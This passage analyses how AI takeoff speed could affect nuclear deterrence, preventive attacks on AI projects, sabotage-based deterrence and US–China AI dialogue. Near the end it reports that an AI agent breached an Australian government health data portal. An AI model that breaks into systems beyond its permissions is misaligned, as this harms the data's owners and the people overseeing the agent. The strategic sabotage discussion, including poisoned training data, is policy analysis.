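Fearon begins with the complexity of a disarming strike, which would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. He expects this to involve thousands of uncertain steps that depend on sensors, missiles and the people who operate them. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would require each step to work about 99.995 per cent of the time. Backup equipment would improve these odds, and some failures wouldn't matter, but automation would add hardware and software that could fail.

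The attacker would also lack some information that no amount of reasoning can supply. For example, a submarine captain could choose a patrol area at random, so the attacker couldn't deduce it.

No one could realistically test a whole disarming strike either. Engineers can find and correct an air traffic system's mistakes because it handles flights every day, but a disarming strike happens once. Simulations depend on assumptions about the enemy, and a president would find it very hard to tell whether an AI's estimate of a 98 per cent chance of success was accurate or badly misleading. Lalwani and Winter-Levy raise the same problem for cyberattacks, because an attacker can't try its malware on the real command network when the rival might take the test for the start of a nuclear attack.

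An attacker can rehearse part of an attack, though, which somewhat weakens Fearon's point. It could follow a rival's submarines for months without firing and check its predictions against later sightings. It would then know a good deal about its ability to find them, but not whether the rival had stronger countermeasures in reserve for a crisis.

Fearon also argues that many countermeasures are fairly cheap. A country could separate its command computers more strictly from outside networks, use printed code tables, keep some bombers in the air, or build decoys, and none of this would require AI as good as the attacker's. Citing a colleague, he suggests that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

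Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. A desperate country might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. These options would be extremely dangerous, partly because devices hidden abroad could be stolen or set off by mistake, but a country attacking a nuclear power would have to rule them all out.

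Fearon concedes that his argument would fail against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders and officers, though he thinks the country might by then have several more urgent problems than nuclear deterrence. He also objects to debates in which someone answers every countermeasure by giving the AI another power. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would lack those powers. His strongest evidence concerns the limits on what an attacker could know before launching, because those limits would remain even if its weapons were excellent.

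### Limits that apply to any computer

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues that some of the calculations needed for a disarming strike may be impossible to finish in time to be useful, even on a quantum computer. The difficulty is sensor fusion, the combining of data from many sensors into one picture of where everything is.

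The number of ways to match detections from different sensors grows quickly with the number of objects. If two sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 3.6 million possible pairings. With 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion. Computers can match two sets of detections efficiently, but no known method always finds the best match quickly for three or more. The defender can keep making the problem larger by adding decoys.

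This kind of result concerns the hardest cases and exact answers. In practice, a computer can often find a good answer without checking every possibility. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. A good answer would be enough for most military purposes, but probably not for a disarming strike.

In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon set out a preliminary framework for the limits that physics and computational difficulty place on a superintelligence. These limits would apply whether it was built in 2031 or 2060. They don't show that every nuclear force is safe, because a small or careless force might present a much easier problem than the theory describes.

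Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine", which would let nuclear deterrence hold. An AI could plan the movements of 50 real launchers and 500 decoys so that they looked alike from space. The attacker would then have to trust both its count of the launchers and its ability to tell them from the decoys.

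### Why the speed of takeoff may still matter

Fearon writes that his arguments "do not depend critically on how soon" AGI or superintelligence arrives, though he thinks an early arrival could be more destabilising because governments might panic. But rivals may have less time to react if superintelligence arrives in 2050 after a one-month takeoff than if it arrives in 2035 after a five-year takeoff.

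Winter-Levy's argument relies on rivals responding, which takes time. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a nuclear force that stayed the same, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. He therefore compares how fast AI progress produces a military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster, those countries face a temporary "window of vulnerability".

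The length of the window is the time the rival needs to field a countermeasure minus the warning it has before the attacker is ready, or zero if the warning is longer. For example, if a countermeasure takes three years to field, a rival with two years of warning is exposed for one year. With six years of warning, it finishes three years early and is never exposed.

Warning time starts when the rival begins to respond, which may be well after it could have noticed the threat. The table applies the three-year countermeasure to the running example, in which human-level AI arrives in 2030. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence can produce a disarming capability, and that doing so takes two years unless otherwise noted.

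| Takeoff interval | Rival starts to respond | Attacker is ready | Warning | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2030 | 2042 | 12 years | None |
| 1 year | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years | None |
| 1 year | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 1 year, with a six-month conversion delay | 2031 | Mid-2031 | 6 months | 2.5 years |

If the attacker needs two years to turn superintelligence into a disarming capability, a rival that starts work as soon as human-level AI appears can avoid exposure even in a one-year takeoff, but one that waits for proof of superintelligence can't. The six-month delay in the last row is hard to believe for a complete disarming strike, which would need sensors and weapons as well as software, but it could apply to an attack on a command network.

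How much warning a rival gets also depends on what the attacker has to build. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a country covering the ocean floor with sensors or building a huge missile defence. An AI that extracted more information from existing satellite images would be almost invisible from outside. The most dangerous improvement might therefore be one that uses data the attacker already has.

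Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction, and notes that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. Even if such a strike were possible for only a few weeks, that would be enough time for an attacker that knew of the opportunity and had its forces ready.

A countermeasure could take much less or much more time than the three years in the example. A navy could send more submarines to sea within days, and an army could cover some roads with netting within months. A new class of submarine might take more than a decade. Exposure ends when the first sufficient countermeasure is ready, even if better ones are years away.

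A country with several kinds of nuclear force is exposed only when all of them are vulnerable at once. Suppose its launchers can be found from 2032 to 2034 and its submarines from 2033 to 2036. An attacker could hope to destroy both only between 2033 and 2034. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so it would be exposed from 2033 to 2036.

The attacker will keep improving too. If it finds a way around the countermeasure after 18 months, the window opens again and the rival needs another response. Each side has time to answer the other's improvements in a long takeoff, but in a very short one, a superintelligent attacker might develop several improvements before its rival had fielded one response. The attacker would still have to put each improvement into service.

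The United States had a partial window during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Research that Winter-Levy cites suggests the Soviet Union was also slow to adapt. The advantage never became large enough for a disarming strike, and the United States didn't attempt one.

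### Why a disarming strike would remain a gamble

Lalwani asks how a president would react if officials said that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the AI had identified every decoy and missed no weapons, and then order an attack that had never been tested. Winter-Levy describes this as launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief. Even if the belief were correct, public opinion, fear of a wider war and moral objections might stop a leader from attacking. These pressures helped restrain the United States when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

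Even with fast technical progress, an attacker would still have to test equipment, rewrite plans and rehearse. Winter-Levy expects these steps to take much longer than the breakthrough itself, particularly because a mistake could provoke the other side into striking first. In the one-year takeoff with one year of exposure, an extra year of preparation would mean that the exposure ended before the attacker could exploit it.

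How much retaliation a leader would accept is a political question. Rodriguez, the interview's host, summarises her guests' position with the example of a first strike that is 95 per cent effective, which would leave 15 of 300 warheads. Most academic specialists think that a country that could still destroy several cities would deter an attack. American policy has long followed the competing "damage limitation" view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces are worth preparing for.

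Under the damage-limitation view, a small improvement in AI matters more. If the United States could reduce expected retaliation from 200 warheads to 15, its threats to escalate might become more credible, and China might give way in a crisis over Taiwan. The balance could then shift without a launch, even if China kept a second-strike capability.

A threat to destroy a rival's nuclear submarines works only if the rival knows that the attacker can find them. If the attacker reveals how it tracks the submarines, the rival has a reason to change their routes and perhaps a good idea of how to hide them. Keeping the capability secret preserves the attacker's advantage but prevents it from using that advantage for coercion. A government might hint at the capability without explaining how it works, but the rival would then have to decide whether it was bluffing.

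Winter-Levy also thinks leaders would find the danger of nuclear retaliation much easier to picture than the danger of losing an AI race, because they know roughly what a nuclear war would do but can only guess what life under a rival's superintelligence would be like. Fearon likewise considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

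Countermeasures could make such a crisis worse. Faster launchers have more accidents, and a government that fears an attack on its command network may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike capability. A country could therefore keep its deterrent throughout a fast takeoff but become more likely to launch nuclear weapons by accident.

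### Two dates to forecast

A forecaster needs separate dates for conventional superiority and for the ability to escape nuclear retaliation. The timing formula can estimate when a country gains conventional superiority if its AI advantage is large enough to produce it. In the running example, that date would be 2036 after a ten-year takeoff and 2033 after a one-year takeoff. Escaping retaliation also requires the attacker to overcome every surviving weapon and countermeasure, so it could come much later or never.

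Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that either great power will ever escape retaliation from the other, and that if this happens, 2036 is the most likely year. A report that gave only 2036 as the forecast would leave out the 85 per cent chance that it never happens. The forecaster should state the probability before the year.

A forecast of when a country could escape nuclear deterrence also needs to estimate when deterrence would return. After a one-year takeoff with two years of warning, a rival might be vulnerable to a disarming strike from 2033 to 2034 and then recover its ability to retaliate, while the leading country kept conventional superiority for much longer. A defence ministry that knew only the start date might prepare for permanent domination, even though the greatest danger would last a year.

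A fast takeoff could change a state's chances of escaping nuclear retaliation more than its chances of gaining conventional superiority, because it might give the state an opportunity to disarm its rival that it would never get in a slow takeoff. That depends on whether the state can build a disarming capability and whether its rival waits too long to respond.

A state might also try to get around nuclear weapons with economic pressure, propaganda or cyberattacks. Winter-Levy thinks AI could create new forms of pressure, but he says such methods have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and still can't make it give up what it considers vital. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to coerce North Korea without threatening its weapons should explain which new kind of pressure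 would work where this economic advantage has failed.

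## How rivals' expectations can bring the effects forward

A government that expects a rival to overtake it in 2033 may decide that its position will never be better than it is now, and act well before 2033. A forecast of a shift in the military balance can therefore cause a crisis years before the predicted shift, even if the forecast is wrong.

### Why a state might attack early

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to a blow that seems imminent. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Other states have considered preventive war and held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually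 a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union.

A government's decision whether to sabotage its rival could depend on how fast it expects takeoff to be. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it sees a 50 per cent chance of being overtaken and thinks sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of preventing that. If it fell behind in a fast takeoff, it would lose 100 units of whatever it values. In a slow one it would lose only 20, because it could copy much of what its rival had done. The sabotage is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 units in the fast case and 4 in the slow case. If the government would lose 15 units to retaliation, it has a reason to attack only when it expects a fast takeoff.

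If the sabotage also carries a 2 per cent risk of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss from it rises from 15 to 35, and it no longer makes sense in either case. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might risk war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

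Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument against racing to superintelligence. A country would race because it expected to gain a decisive military advantage. If its rival also expected the country to gain that advantage, and cared above all about survival, the rival would have a strong reason to stop the project by force.

### What AGI can do and what leaders think it can do

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it. But he argues that what leaders believe about the pace of progress matters more for deterrence than the actual pace.

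Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030 and takeoff lasts ten years, but leaders in Beijing expect it to last six months. They might attack American data centres in 2030 to stop a takeoff that would not have finished until 2040. If they instead expected a slow takeoff and it was fast, they might do nothing until it was too late. Similarly, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming nuclear strike may act on that fear even if the strike would fail.

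In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether states might be tempted to go to war to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to others, and which variables would make a preventive attack more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Burdette doesn't think such a war is likely. In July 2025 he, Mueller and two colleagues published an article on six ways AI could cause the next big war, "and Why It Probably Won't".

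Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders that AGI could transform the world lets them prepare for it, but may also give them a motive to attack. Mueller recommends that a country in the lead avoid overselling AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

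Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to expect a sudden defeat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to put the technology to better use. China would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to attack them.

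These beliefs could change suddenly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Chinese leaders might recognise the danger only when takeoff is well under way, with very little time to decide what to do.

### Less time to respond or more years of rivalry

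Suppose a rival needs four months to establish that an intelligence explosion has begun, three months to agree on a response and five to prepare it. In a one-year takeoff, it would be ready to act just as superintelligence arrives, but in a ten-year takeoff it would have nine years left and could try several other things first.

Leaders have two reasons to act on weak evidence. They have little time, and an attack on a rival's chips causes a longer delay if it comes before software progress has accelerated. With the average exponents from the equation for software progress, a laboratory that lost half its chips on the day it automated AI research, and couldn't replace them, would need 45 months to make the progress that would otherwise take 17. On that day, there would be hardly any evidence that progress was going to accelerate. If the laboratory lost the chips in month 12 instead, it would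 need 25 months in total, so the attack would delay it by eight months rather than 28.

A slow takeoff gives more warning, but it also prolongs the rivalry. If a one-year takeoff carries a 5 per cent risk of war, and each year of a ten-year takeoff carries a 1 per cent risk, the slow takeoff carries about twice the total risk of war. The totals would be equal if the yearly risk in the slow takeoff fell to about half a per cent. Governments might use the time to lower the risk by negotiating inspections and building better defences, or they might spend it becoming more suspicious of each other.

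The dispute over Taiwan could become more dangerous during a long takeoff. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the island, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over it more likely to end in war. A takeoff that took years would depend much more on new chips than a very fast one driven by software, in which laboratories would mostly use chips they already had.

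### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues that a faster arrival of AGI could make the world safer. She worries most about a long "pre-AGI zone", in which states don't know how capable their rivals' AI is, what the rivals intend or what would provoke them. She compares this zone to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

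Kreps thinks AGI itself could then reduce misunderstandings. It might show a president how a blockade would look to the other side, or what sanctions would do to the economy. If both governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She acknowledges that a state open about its AI could lose out to a more secretive one, and that errors in a trusted system could cause escalation.

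Her case for speed applies to the time before AGI and doesn't imply that a short takeoff interval would be safer. Whenever AGI arrives, it could take six months or ten years to become superintelligence. A short interval might bring back the uncertainty she worries about, since rivals would have to guess at abilities that changed every few weeks. She also assumes that other governments can see progress as it happens, through published test results and the size of training runs. A secret rush to AGI would shorten the ambiguous period, but rivals would be no more certain during it.

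Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees the speed of progress as a danger in itself. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some had held models back for many months. He expects armed forces to face the same pressure as they automate. The result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening.

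Brundage also doubts that the Cold War is a reassuring precedent. The superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutual assured destruction, build up contacts between their armed forces and agree on ways to avoid accidents. Even so, they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown the need for one. He thinks that with AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and a state with incomplete information might believe it had to strike first.

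Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity that hurrying could shorten. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, hurrying would save very little time. Their worries are still compatible, because a long, secretive approach to AGI followed by a takeoff of a few months would combine the dangers that each describes.

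### The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the possibility of preventive attack to keep the peace, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and no state would try because each would know this. Rivals would have a reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control.

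The threats escalate in five steps. The first is spying on developers' phones and messages. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders corrupt training data or hackers make chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and the fourth is missile strikes on the same targets. In the fifth, a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

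Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it. To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what they would do at each step of escalation, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

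If the threat of sabotage worked, it would lengthen the takeoff interval. In the running example with a one-year takeoff, superintelligence would arrive in 2031 and shift the military balance in 2033. If the threat delayed superintelligence until at least 2034, the first shift would instead come in 2036, when armed forces finished integrating human-level AI. If the threat failed to deter anyone, states might start attacking each other's data centres in 2030, three years before AI would otherwise shift the balance.

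### Detection, timing and escalation

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites could easily spot a huge government project in the desert. Satellites would show new buildings, but a software intelligence explosion could take place in data centres that had been running for years. Inspections would help if the leading country allowed them, but it would have the least reason to allow them when it was close to success.

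Timing is another difficulty for MAIM. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so the leader would want to hurry and the rival to strike early. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so.

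Escalation may be the hardest problem. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are more practical but harder to deter. Mueller points out that a state that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. He adds that a threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly give up its own AI industry to destroy the leader's.

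Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it makes a poor threat. Training runs often fail on their own, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, and this would help conceal an attack. But a developer that blames a bug for a failed run has no reason to abandon the project. Attackers would have to reveal enough to frighten the developer without giving its government grounds for retaliation.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would invest in intelligence, in keeping up with AI progress and in making its society harder to disrupt. Mazarr concedes that leaders might behave differently if they faced a single threshold beyond which they could lose everything. His plan therefore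 fits a long takeoff interval best. MAIM is a response to the fear of a short interval, but a short interval would leave the least time to detect and sabotage a project.

### When two countries would hold back

Sabotage would be unnecessary if both countries developed AGI carefully. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models when both countries would have an incentive to do so. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives a benefit *A* and the other a benefit *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a probability *x*, less than a half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* from misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

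The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful. If this gain exceeds the cost, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does. If the cost is larger, they face a coordination game in which neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to.

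If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows the expected payoffs for one cost below 12 and one above it.

| Choices | Cost of 8 (prisoner's dilemma) | Cost of 15 (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 74 for that country, 50 for the other | 67 for that country, 43 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 62 each | 55 each |

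A short takeoff interval could turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the second country expected to benefit much less because the first would soon have superintelligence, *B* might fall from 40 to 10. The left-hand side would then rise to 0.2 × 90 = 18, above the cost of 15. A fast takeoff might also make accidents worse. If that raised the cost above 18, each country would again have a reason to hold back as long as the other did.

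Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the contest. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, each country can punish cheating by accelerating in later rounds, and both care more about what they gain before AGI arrives. The closer AGI seems, the weaker the threat of punishment becomes, because the cheater might win before the punishment takes effect.

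The model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and that both governments agree about the benefits and risks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments may disagree. If the United States put the cost at 15 and China put it at 8, China would accelerate regardless of what the United States did. The United States would then do better by accelerating too, with an expected payoff of 55 instead of 43. Verification could show each country what the other was doing without resolving their disagreement about the danger.

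The model also leaves out sabotage, because each country chooses only how fast to develop AGI.

### How much time people think they have

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants face a simulated crisis and consider what the US president should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first hear that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later they learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support.

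The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American AI or holding back Chinese AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

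People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their decisions, and six American-focused runs can't show how Chinese leaders would react. But the results illustrate how believing in a short takeoff could be dangerous even if the belief were mistaken. Officials who think they must act quickly might skip the usual procedures, which give them time to question a company's claims or a weak intelligence report. Predd and colleagues found that participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. That ability would be most useful if the government built it before a crisis.

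### Preparing without knowing the speed

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a plan that doesn't depend on predicting how AGI will develop. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The plan aims to avoid disaster and keep options open, not to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive a period of weakness would have less reason to attack out of fear, and its rivals would gain less by attacking it.

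Mueller's chapter in the earlier collection gives examples of how a country could become more resilient. It could hide important sites, keep spare capacity in allied countries and make sure no single loss would stop everything. It could also get better at tracing secret attacks. Most of these measures don't threaten anyone, but the country has to pay for them in advance. Private companies might resist the loss of efficiency, and attackers could look for whatever remained unprotected.

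Frelinger and Mueller intend the strategy to work at any takeoff speed, but it would still have to be in place before superintelligence arrives. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031, a country whose backup data centres take two years to build has to start by 2029, before human-level AI exists. With a ten-year takeoff, it could wait for human-level AI before starting and still finish eight years before superintelligence.

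### The US–China dialogue

Mueller also recommends that the United States and China discuss how to reduce the risks from AI, and they have started to do so. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as just another name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

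They also agreed to set up a separate channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster VOA, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that an AI agent breaking into websites in the US or China would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

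On 11 November, about six weeks after the summit, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said the two countries had established the dialogue but were still setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

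A working communication channel could prevent a crisis in which one government mistakes an AI accident for a deliberate act. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. If an American agent did the same in China, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. The channel would be much less help to a government that feared a rival was about to reach superintelligence, because a laboratory can make rapid progress without any incident to report.
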